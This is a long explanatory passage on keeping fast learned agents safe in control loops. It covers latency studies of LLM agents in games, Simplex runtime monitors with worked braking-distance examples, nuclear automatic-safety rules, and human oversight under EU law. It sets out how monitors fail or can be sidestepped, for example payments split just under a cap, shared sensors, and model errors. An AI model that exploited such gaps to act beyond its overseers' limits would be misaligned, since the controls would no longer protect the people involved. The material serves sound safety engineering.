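A simpler design would use one reasoning model and stop it when its time runs out. Wen and colleagues tried this with R1 and a limit of 4,000 tokens. R1 scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.39 for V3, which barely reasons. R1 produced useful moves mainly when its reasoning ended within the limit. When the limit cut it off, it had usually not produced a move, so the game applied the default.

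A looser limit of 8,000 tokens raised R1's score on medium tasks from 0.02 to 0.22 in Snake and from 0 to 0.66 in Overcooked, the only game in which R1 beat V3 at that limit. R1 still scored 0 in Freeway. Setting a budget in advance did not solve the problem either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with a built-in control for reasoning length, often exceeded the budget.

Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a short program that then chose the moves. This worked well in Freeway, where a program can search every possible crossing. In Snake, one such program searched only five moves ahead and missed dangers beyond that.

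### Training under a clock

AgileThinker's designers fix the share of time for each thread in advance, although the best share changes during a game. A frog on an empty road can afford to wait, while a frog in front of a car cannot. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a single model to decide when to stop thinking. They used Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Their method makes three changes to ordinary training:

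- The game keeps running while the model reasons, so a slow answer can cost it the reward.
- Each new state of the game enters the model's context while it is still reasoning. Without this, the model could finish a careful argument about a situation that no longer exists.
- The clock speeds up gradually. Every step of the game lasts 1,600 tokens at first, and the interval shrinks by a constant ratio after every 40 of the 640 training steps.

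For a final interval of 50 tokens, the ratio is (50 / 1,600)^(40 / 640), or about 0.81. Each reduction shortens the interval by about a fifth, so the model still has 283 tokens per step halfway through training. Models that trained at full speed from the start learned less.

In Snake with 50 tokens per step, a model trained in games that wait for its move earned 0.02 of the possible reward on familiar kinds of task. Practice against a running clock raised the score to 0.55, fresh observations raised it to 0.60, and the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. The gradual speed-up helped much less on a kind of task absent from training, where the corresponding scores were 0.01, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.60.

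Schneider and colleagues also separated failures to act from wrong actions. The table gives their results for an unfamiliar version of Frogger, a road-crossing game in which the frog must cross and return. During training, the fixed-budget model had to choose an action before each step ended.

| Training method | Tokens per step | Lost by not acting | Lost by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
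| Games that wait | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Games that wait | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Fixed budget | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The new method, which lets the model set its own thinking time, won by far the most games at high speed, but it did not always act in time. It sometimes set the time wrongly, and at the highest speed it lost 19 per cent of its games by not acting. The model with a fixed thinking budget always acted in time, which matters to a safety engineer. The new method is clearly better for winning games, but not obviously better under a hard deadline, where every failure to act counts.

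AgileThinker earned an average of only 18 per cent of the reward on unfamiliar tasks in this study. This doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' result, because Schneider and colleagues built their version from a small model trained in games that wait for the agent to act, and gave it between 50 and 400 tokens per step instead of thousands. With so few tokens, there is hardly time for the first thread, so a second can contribute little.

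### The same games, paused and running

Token clocks leave out network delays and differences in speed between models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures time in real seconds instead. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The agent's last command stays in force until its next one takes effect. Progress is scored from 0 to 100.

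Pan and colleagues compared two models on the same tasks, both with the game paused during each response and with it running. In the running games, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning LLM, took about 19 s per response. Jev, a decision model, took about half a second because it scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing an argument. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 43.9 in paused games and 1.5 in running games, while Jev averaged 28.3 and 13.5.

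Even a short delay can make a sound decision fatal. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 ms, and turning left was safe when the agent received the position. The agent took 824 ms to reply. By then the snake had moved down a square, so the left turn took it into a deadly piece of decoy food.

Pan and colleagues therefore distinguish response latency, the time until the reply arrives, from action age, the time until the game applies it. If the agent received the position at the start of a 667 ms interval and replied after 824 ms, the game would not apply the reply until the end of the next interval, at 1,334 ms. Designers of safety functions allow for two PLC scans for the same reason.

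Answering quickly was not enough to play well. All ten decision models in the study responded in under a second on average, but the best scored only 16.6. That model took 0.82 s, while the fastest took 0.25 s and scored 7.4.

Pan and colleagues used the slower model, GPT-6.1-sol, between games so that play did not have to wait for it. It studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the game and wrote short instructions, such as to keep an escape route open in Snake. New instructions replaced the old ones only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average on the final test tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2.

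The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models, although one of them did worse at two of the games. The method works only if the teacher can save and replay situations, which is seldom possible with a physical process. Pan and colleagues also warn that a fast agent could apply a harmful instruction many times before a person intervenes.

### How much accuracy to give up for speed

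Developers can also make a model faster by making it smaller or by storing its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, with fewer bits. Both methods make the model somewhat less accurate. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best compromise between speed and accuracy in a trading simulation and in Street Fighter, a fighting game. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

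The simulated exchange gives better prices to traders that respond sooner. The largest model, with its numbers stored in 8 bits, took 801 ms to respond and gained 23.1 per cent in a day. When Kang and colleagues stored a fifth of its layers in 4 bits instead, it took 713 ms and gained 26.5 per cent. With two fifths of the layers in 4 bits, it took 623 ms, but the gain fell to 12.9 per cent. With three fifths in 4 bits, the model no longer worked. A model half the size responded in 394 ms but made bad trades and lost 12.9 per cent.

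In Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion parameters and a latency of 195 ms earned the highest rating. The smallest model took 142 ms and ranked well below it. The game accepts only about one action every 200 ms, so the smallest model gained nothing from its extra speed. Similarly, once an agent can reliably meet a process deadline, any spare time is better spent on accuracy.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The trading test covers two stocks on one day in August 2024, and Kang and colleagues report the best compression setting they found for each model. In Street Fighter, the best setting raised the win rate against an uncompressed model from 72.5 to 80 per cent, a difference of three matches in 40.

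### Robots with a slow planner and fast reflexes

Roboticists divide the work in a similar way. A slow model interprets the scene and sets a goal, and a fast motor policy turns the goal and the latest sensor readings into movement. Pan and colleagues cite GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, as one of several systems that combine fast control with slower planning.

Suppose the planner needs 0.5 s and the motor policy 10 ms. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre during one planning cycle and 1 cm during one motor cycle. If a person reaches into its path between plans, only the motor policy can react in time.

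*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests a two-speed agent in a simulator where a robot has to collect valuable objects before fire, flood or wind destroys them. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second, and after each decision it advances by the agent's thinking time, rounded up to a whole frame. A response that takes 2.54 s therefore leaves the robot standing still for 77 frames.

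GPT-5 saved 0.73 of the objects' value in the fires when thinking took no simulated time, and 0.35 when its delays counted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about 13 s per response, fell from 0.77 to 0.10. A robot that followed simple written rules scored 0.33 without delays and 0.35 with them.

Zheng and colleagues combined those rules with an LLM. The rules choose an action at once, and the LLM checks in the background whether that action still makes sense and replaces it if not. Averaged over the three hazards, the rules alone saved 0.19 of the value and the best LLM alone saved 0.25, while the combination saved 0.37. The score rose to 0.44 when an LLM also prepared a list of goals in advance, which the agent discarded once the scene had changed too much. Zheng and colleagues had fine-tuned the background LLM for the task, so part of the gain may come from that extra training.

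The version that scored 0.37 has no learned component in its fast part. It resembles the layered plant design, in which a fixed program acts and an LLM adjusts that program. A two-speed agent goes beyond that design only when its fast part is also learned, and its supporters then have to show that the fast part is safe as well as quick.

### From games to plants

Games are convenient for measuring delay, but they allow failures that would be unacceptable in a plant. In Freeway, an agent hit by a car goes back to the start. An average score of 0.58 may be good in a game, but a hard deadline allows no misses. The agents also receive accurate descriptions of the current state, often including the speed of every car, whereas a plant's sensors respond late and sometimes fail. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out the errors and delays of vision.

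The steps in these experiments were also long by the standards of a safety function. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 s per token on DeepSeek's servers, so their most demanding setting of 4,000 tokens corresponds to about three minutes per step. When they repeated the experiment with a real clock and six-minute steps, AgileThinker again beat the simpler agents, scoring 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked. In the gas vessel described earlier, the equipment leaves 3.4 s for a decision after the trip point, which is enough for about 72 tokens at 0.047 s per token.

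Schneider and colleagues' shortest interval, 50 tokens, would take about 2.4 s at that rate, and less on faster hardware. Their work is therefore closer to industrial timescales than Wen and colleagues', but both groups list the token clock as a limitation. Schneider and colleagues add that nobody can slow down the physical world to train an agent gradually.

Limiting an agent's tokens also doesn't guarantee that it will respond on time. Wen and colleagues found an almost perfect linear relation between tokens and running time, but they fitted it to the total time of whole runs, where quick and slow responses partly cancel out. A deadline applies to each response. In Pan and colleagues' Mario tests, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, an LLM sold for its speed, had a median latency of 0.88 s, yet one response in 20 took 13.6 s or longer. A token limit also doesn't limit the time spent in a network or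 a queue, and whether engineers can bound the entire response time is a separate dispute.

These objections are weaker for tasks with soft or firm deadlines, some of which also have no good conventional controller. Simple rules recovered less than a fifth of the value in Zheng and colleagues' rescue scenes, so an agent that is usually on time could be a real improvement there.

### What happens when the agent is late

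Each of these real-time games needs a rule for what happens when the agent misses a deadline. Whether the agent is then safe depends on the rule and on where the agent is. For example, continuing in the same direction is harmless on an open board but fatal next to a wall, and standing still is safe on the pavement but not in front of a car.

A default action that is safe once may be unsafe when repeated. Suppose a snake can survive one missed turn but not two in a row, and 5 per cent of replies are late. If the delays are independent, two consecutive misses occur on average once every 420 moves, or about every 4.7 minutes at the 1.5 moves per second of Pan and colleagues' Snake. Real delays often cluster because a busy server stays busy for a while, so double misses would be more frequent.

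For the gas vessel, keeping the last command would be disastrous if the inlet valve had failed open, because the pressure would keep rising. The default must be to shut off the gas, triggered by a timer no later than 3.4 s after the trip point. A late answer from the agent then causes an unnecessary shutdown at worst. But in that case the timer and the shutoff valve keep the vessel safe, and the agent's punctuality only affects how often the plant stops.

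An aircraft that is unstable by design has no comparable default, so a learned agent flying it alone would have to respond in time on every cycle unless another controller was ready to take over.

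## The view that automatic safeguards should supervise at machine speed

A learned agent's late response matters less if a simpler controller can take over in time. Supporters of automatic safeguards would therefore allow learned agents into the fast control loop, provided that a small, trusted program checks the process on every cycle and can replace the agent when necessary. People oversee such a system mainly by setting limits beforehand, which machines enforce faster than anyone could follow.

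### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants already use automatic safeguards for fast faults. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault can develop in less than about 30 minutes. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, the plant should stay safe for that long without help from its operators.

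During the 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system before the automatic equipment does, or step in if that equipment fails. If they start one by mistake, they can cause an unnecessary shutdown. However, they cannot switch off or weaken a working safety system while the protection signal for it is still active, so their mistakes cannot prevent a necessary shutdown.

ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle. It does not come from measurements of how fast people respond, and ONR notes that a proper estimate would differ for each event and plant. The reasoning is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault appears, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. Designers must therefore give the automatic systems enough capacity to handle a fault without operators, for example by storing enough cooling water.

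Suppose a fault calls for a safety system, and the control room displays this one minute later. Analysts estimate that the operators need 12 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan a response, and 5 minutes to carry it out. ONR counts time from the display, and the plant's safety analysis cannot assume that the operators begin carrying out the response until 30 minutes after that, at minute 31, which puts their finish at minute 36. The plant can rely on a manual start if the safety system has to start by minute 40, but it needs an automatic one if the deadline is minute 25, even though the operators would probably have finished by minute 18.

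The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes for existing reactors, but it counts from the event that causes the fault. If the control room takes four minutes to show a problem, WENRA's period gives operators 26 minutes after they learn of it, while ONR's gives them 30. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. The passage that ONR quotes gives no starting point for either figure. The IAEA's separate design requirements count from when the event is detected, but they specify only that the time be "sufficiently long".

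ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. For example, it may count a crane driver as a safeguard well within 30 minutes if the driver is already controlling the load, hears a clear alarm and only has to stop the crane. The nuclear precedent therefore supports automatic action mainly where a fault is both fast and hard to diagnose.

### How runtime assurance works

Nuclear safety systems guard against faults in the plant. Runtime assurance uses a similar safeguard against a controller that nobody fully trusts. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has three parts:

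- The untrusted controller, such as a learned agent, normally runs the equipment.
- The fallback controller is simpler and usually slower or more cautious, but engineers have verified it.
- The monitor decides which of the two controls the equipment.

The monitor's decision depends on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback controller can return the system to normal without breaking a safety limit on the way. Staying within the safety limits matters because a stable system can still be unsafe, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. For example, a robot may reliably return to its path but hit something on the way.

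If R is the recoverable set, each control cycle goes as follows:

1. The monitor reads the current state, x.
2. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state x′ that the command would produce by the end of the cycle.
4. If x′ is in R, the equipment carries out the command. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

Suppose the system starts inside R. The check approves only commands that keep it there. A rejected command never reaches the equipment, so the fallback takes over while the system can still recover. The same argument applies to every later cycle, however bad the agent's proposals are. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Synergistic Simplex*, assuming that the check never approves an unsafe command, that the system starts in a safe state, and that from every safe state the fallback has an action that leads to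 another safe state.

A monitor that checks only the current state could switch too late, because one bad command might take the system out of R before the next check. To prevent this, engineers can have the monitor predict the next state, or they can shrink R by the furthest the system can move in one cycle. They also need a rule for returning control to the agent. If the monitor returned control as soon as the system re-entered R, the two controllers might alternate rapidly at the edge, so the monitor usually waits until the system is well inside R.

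### A robot's stopping distance

For example, if a robot drives at up to 2 m/s and its fallback controller simply brakes at 4 m/s², the switching rule can be expressed as a number using the braking distance. The braking distance from speed v at braking rate a is v² / (2a), so from top speed the robot needs 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 m to stop.

The robot also keeps moving before the brakes take hold. If the check takes 20 ms and the brakes take another 80 ms to respond, the robot travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m in the meantime. With t as the total delay, the full distance is

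d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m.

The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is at least 0.7 m away. At 0.6 m, the robot would be outside the recoverable set and would hit the obstacle even if the brakes worked perfectly.

The learned agent's latency does not appear in this formula because the monitor doesn't wait for the agent. The robot would still stop in time if the agent took 2.8 s, which Zakerian measured for a typical LLM call. If the monitor itself needed such a call, the robot would travel another 5.6 m before braking. A person who took one second to press a stop button would add 2 m.

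The engineers' other choices also affect the limit. Raising the top speed to 4 m/s increases the distance to 2.4 m, so a sensor with a 2 m range would no longer be enough. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the person covers 0.9 m during the 0.6 s the robot needs to stop from 2 m/s, so the monitor has to switch at 1.6 m.

### Alternatives to switching

Monitors can also intervene less abruptly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares Simplex with three other designs.

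A safety filter changes the agent's command as little as possible. If the agent commands 2 m/s and only 1.4 m/s is safe, the filter sends 1.4 m/s. To find the smallest safe change, the filter must solve an optimisation problem on every cycle. For many systems, engineers cannot easily bound how long that takes. Near a limit, the filter may also switch on and off rapidly and wear out the equipment.

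A blending design mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This makes the handover smoother, but the commands can cancel out. If the agent steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture sends the machine straight into it.

During operation, the remaining design calculates every state the system could reach over the next few moments. This gives the agent more freedom because only the present situation has to be covered, but the calculation may not finish within the control cycle. Simplex can do most of its calculation in advance. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to calculate the recoverable set for one configuration of their fallback controller. During operation, the monitor only has to check whether the predicted state is in that set, which took 0.028 ms on average.

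### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems with neural networks as the untrusted controllers. The first was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a rod upright at the arm's end. The monitor ran every 2 ms and the controllers every 4 ms.

The monitor reduced the angles and speeds of the arm and rod to a single number, where 0 meant perfect balance and 1 marked the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback took over at 1 and gave control back below 0.1. In one recorded run, someone pushed the pendulum, and the neural network was driving it towards a fall when the monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance.

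The monitor also checked that the network had delivered a fresh command. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest response beat the 4 ms deadline by about 0.02 ms. In this design, a missed deadline is a reason to switch to the fallback.

Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step to save computing time. They argue that their estimated recoverable set was much smaller than the real one, and they never saw the pendulum jump out of it. The shortcut is sensible for a laboratory pendulum, but the step-by-step safety argument does not hold without the prediction.

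The second system was a rover that drove along a corridor. Its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, delivered new data every 100 ms. The monitor used three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s for an obstacle in the outer zone and to 1 m/s for one in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again.

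When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within the 100 ms cycle. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor repeatedly slowed the rover, which reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

### From the model to the real robot

A recoverable set is only as accurate as the model engineers use to calculate it. Jäger and colleagues' 2026 experiments show how large the error can be. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path and began a new control cycle every 50 ms. They reversed the robot's steering commands to imitate a failing controller.

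They first simulated the robot with the same equations they used to calculate the recoverable set. Looking one cycle ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, and the worst deviation was 0.98 m. They then drove the real robot in circles. The table combines their results for three circle sizes and three sets of fallback controllers.

| How far the monitor looked ahead | Largest deviation from the path | Times the fallback took over | Violations of the 1 m limit |
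|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (1 cycle) | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s (5 cycles) | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s (10 cycles) | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s (15 cycles) | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The real robot strayed more than 11 m with the setting that had been safe in the ideal simulation, whose equations left out effects such as wheel slip. Looking 0.5 s ahead seemed sufficient in a more detailed simulation that matched the real robot much more closely, but that setting failed three times on the robot itself. Only the 0.75 s setting kept every configuration within the limit.

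Jäger and colleagues found a safe setting by trial, so the proof for the simplified model does not cover the real robot. They hope to include effects such as wheel slip and slow motors in future calculations. In their final test, a neural network drove the robot along an urban track while the monitor looked 0.6 s ahead. The largest deviation was 0.41 m, which is encouraging, but three runs are a very small sample.

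The monitor was fast enough in all 81,749 measurements. Its slowest check took 4.13 ms, less than a tenth of the control cycle. But that was almost 150 times the average, and a check outside this sample could take longer. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal analysis of the timing.

### The price of caution

A safeguard that switches early is safer but makes less use of the learned agent. In Jäger and colleagues' 2025 simulations, the robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting positions, on 100 random paths each, and excluded from the recoverable set some positions from which it failed to settle on the path. From inside that set, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m. Because the robot could move 0.05 m in one control cycle, they set the switching limit 0.05 m lower, at 0.631 m.

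On a square track with sharp corners, a deliberately undertrained controller strayed up to 2.753 m. The safeguard reduced this to 0.936 m but also lowered the average speed from 0.805 to 0.500 m/s. The reduced deviation met the 1 m requirement but exceeded the predicted 0.681 m, because the random paths had not included corners as sharp.

With a fully trained controller and the safeguard, the robot averaged 0.492 m/s on the same track and strayed up to 0.708 m. The fallback controller alone averaged 0.490 m/s and strayed up to 0.539 m. The learned controller therefore added almost no speed there and made the robot less accurate. It did better on a gently curving track, averaging 0.543 m/s compared with the fallback's 0.498 m/s. The fallback kept control for at least 12.45 s each time it took over, which partly explains the poor result at corners.

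False alarms can be an even bigger problem. Bansal and colleagues simulated a car whose neural network failed to notice a parked obstacle. The monitor used a simple LiDAR detector, which is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor. For example, if k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m, the detector finds every obstacle half a metre high within 20 m. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop in that distance.

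When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in all ten runs with the network alone and stopped every time with the monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car completed only one of ten routes, because the monitor could not tell the lanes apart and kept making emergency stops. Bansal and colleagues ended each run when the car stopped, so a real car might have continued after a delay. But an unnecessary emergency stop can cause an accident if another car is close behind.

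Bansal and colleagues then let the monitor use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes were. The monitor now only released the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane, and the car completed seven of ten routes, still without a collision. It took about 15 s per route, while the network alone took 10.5 s.

The improvement makes the monitor depend partly on the system it is supposed to check. Bansal and colleagues accept this if the borrowed information is independent of the function the monitor guards, here obstacle detection. They also argue that a car with wrong lane information is unsafe anyway. Suppose the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong. Suppose also that the lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.5, the missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.8 if nothing intervenes, and the lane error misleads the monitor with probability 0.5. In their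 model, the probability of an accident is 0.5 with the strict monitor, 0.7 with the one that borrows lane information, and 0.9 with no monitor.

Giving up some safety for fewer false alarms may be worthwhile if both estimates are rarely wrong at once. But in the tests, both came from a single model using the same camera and LiDAR. One disturbance could corrupt both, so they may be wrong together more often than if their errors were independent.

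Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A monitor that runs every 50 ms makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the system stops unnecessarily about every 14 hours, which gives operators a reason to loosen the limits. Nesti and colleagues kept their rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. They considered this safe because the neural network could not ask for more than 1 m/s. Their simulated attack removed that restriction, so the rover's safe arrival in that test does not show that the side zones were large enough.

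### Limits that are hard to write down

A monitor can only enforce a limit that engineers have expressed in terms it can measure. This is easy for pressure, speed or distance, but harder when the rule concerns the meaning of a scene. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex safeguard for machines that use LLMs and similar large models. They point out that safety rules refer to objects and their relationships, whereas a camera delivers pixels. A learned model therefore has to identify the objects before the monitor can apply a rule about pedestrians, and any mistake the model makes carries over into the monitor's decision.

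Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues list two unsolved problems here: writing complete specifications and keeping a simplified description of the world accurate. They recommend that a model which identifies objects should report "unknown" when its inputs are unreliable, so that the monitor can slow down or stop. This helps when the model's uncertainty can be detected, but not when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

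Agents that act through software raise the same difficulty. A monitor can block any payment above €500, but it cannot easily block payments that the company would later regret. A fast agent could make 100 payments of €499 within seconds, so the monitor must also limit the total. It must reject irreversible commands, such as deleting the only copy of a file, before they run, because no fallback can undo them.

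Supporters can reply that engineers only need to describe a region in which nothing terrible can happen, rather than every good action, and can make that region smaller when they are unsure. For the robot, a rule about distance covers collisions with pedestrians, dogs and parcels. This reply is good for physical dangers that a few measurements capture, but weaker for payments or messages, where a harmful action can look exactly like a harmless one.

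### When the safeguard fails

The safety argument for Simplex also depends on the sensors, the monitor and the fallback all working. Bansal and colleagues exclude sensor failures and assume that obstacles do not move. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, both the monitor and the neural network relied on the same LiDAR for distances. If the LiDAR had missed a wall, neither would have braked.

The pendulum's neural network and its safeguard also shared one chip. Nesti and colleagues separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. They note that separate computers would add size, weight and power consumption, which may be too much for a small robot. Process plants, by contrast, keep the controller and its safeguard in separate equipment.

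A safeguard's failures matter more if the agent relies on it often. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the agent issues ten dangerous commands a year, one gets through about once a century, but if it issues 1,000, one gets through about once a year. A monitor can therefore make an unreliable agent safer, but the remaining risk still depends on how often the agent issues dangerous commands. Engineers can add a second independent safeguard, or withdraw an agent that triggers the first too often.

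A broken sensor can also trigger a safeguard unnecessarily. ONR's rule prevents operators from turning off a safety system while a protection signal requires it to run, and the signal may be wrong. The usual result is lost output if the plant can shut down safely. An automatic response to a false reading could be dangerous in an aircraft, so the case for letting people override the safeguard is stronger there.

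### Preset limits as human oversight

Critics question whether people oversee a system at all if they only set a limit months earlier. The engineer who set the robot's limit at 0.7 m does not know what the robot is doing today. The person on duty may see a danger the limit does not cover, and some laws require that a person be able to intervene while the system is running.

Supporters answer that a person who cannot respond in time has no real control over the outcome. If someone had to approve the robot's emergency stop, the robot would hit the obstacle while they were still reading the request. That person would be responsible for harm they could not prevent. If engineers instead choose the limit beforehand, they can test it and ask others to review it.

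With preset limits, the machine makes the urgent decision, but people can still make slower ones later. Nesti and colleagues' rover stops automatically but waits for a person before it drives on. Nuclear operators can start a safety system early, and take over more of the work once they have had time to understand the fault. Engineers can review each automatic stop afterwards and adjust the limits.

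This view is convincing for dangers that a monitor can measure and a fallback can stop. But automatic safeguards do not help with harmful actions that stay within their limits, which the agent can take at full speed without anyone checking them. People would need more time to check those actions, and the only way to give them that time may be to make the agent wait.

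## The view that a person must be able to intervene, even if the system has to wait

People who hold this view can accept that a machine closes a valve or brakes a robot without asking. They worry about decisions that need a person's judgement or authority, which a fast agent may carry out before anyone can object. They would slow the agent down or change the process until a person has enough time to intervene. The nine agencies' advice to limit AI control without a human in the loop is consistent with this view.

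### Judgement and authority

A monitor can check whether an action is allowed, but some allowed actions should still be a person's decision. Suppose a power grid is short of supply and an agent has to disconnect one of two districts. Either choice keeps the grid within its electrical limits, so a monitor would accept both. The important questions are who would lose power and who has the right to impose that loss.

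Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, distinguish permission, which concerns blocking forbidden actions, from authority, which requires the right person to make an informed judgement before a consequential action takes effect. The need for that judgement can vary by case. An agent that relies on a credit score, for example, needs closer oversight when the score is near the decision threshold, because an error there is more likely to change the outcome. Nannini and colleagues say that no existing system adjusts oversight for each action in this way.

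People cannot set limits in advance that cover everything a learned agent might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) therefore conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people have to assess some actions while the agent is running.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, quote most of the detailed requirements. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the design must enable overseers to:

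- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay alert to the human tendency to trust automated systems too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Because the last item requires a safe state, switching the system off may not be enough. If an agent controls the gas vessel's inlet valve, switching off the agent's software could leave the valve open, so a stop procedure would also have to shut off the gas.

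Article 14 does not require an agent to wait for a person to approve every action. As Nannini and colleagues read it, prior approval is necessary only if the provider's risk assessment finds that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. They treat biometric identification as an exception, where the duty is absolute.

Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap between design and use. Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it when certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues do not think the Act clearly obliges deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. A system could therefore have a good stop procedure but nobody able to use it in time.

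These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. The new date for regulated products is 2 August 2028.

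The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also narrows the definition of a safety component. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. One intended solely for automation or for optimising performance does not count. An agent that raises a plant's gas supply pressure to increase production could therefore fall outside the definition, even though a higher pressure shortens the process safety time. Article 14 would then apply only if the agent were high-risk for some other reason.

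### Autonomous machines from January 2027

Robots and other industrial machines come under a different law, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), which applies from January 2027. The 2026 amendment took products under this regulation out of the direct application of the AI Act (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*), so Article 14 does not bind their makers directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

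The Machinery Regulation already has a rule on supervising autonomous mobile machines, such as warehouse and farm robots. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery association CEMA, explains that a robot in autonomous mode must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. A white paper by HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, describes this supervision as remote. The human is on the loop, able to intervene without having to approve each action. The regulation excludes cars, aircraft and ships, but it can apply to machinery mounted on them.

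A remote stop helps only if the alert comes early enough. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 m while its supervisor takes 10 s to work out what an alert means. The regulation also requires the information needed to control a machine to be clear and not overload the operator, which is harder when one person supervises many robots.

For faster dangers, the European Union's rules rely on automatic equipment. If someone opens an interlocked guard, the machine must receive a stop command at once. If a person could reach the moving parts before they became safe, a lock must keep the guard closed and make the person wait until the danger has passed.

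### Holding actions that nobody can undo

When an agent acts through software, the simplest way to gain time is to hold its irreversible actions and let the others run. Nannini and colleagues list emailing outsiders, making payments, changing live databases and releasing code as examples of irreversible actions. Reviewing such an action afterwards is not enough if a mistake would create an unacceptable risk. They recommend asking for confirmation before high-impact actions, offering an undo function where possible, and letting deployers adjust which actions the agent may take alone.

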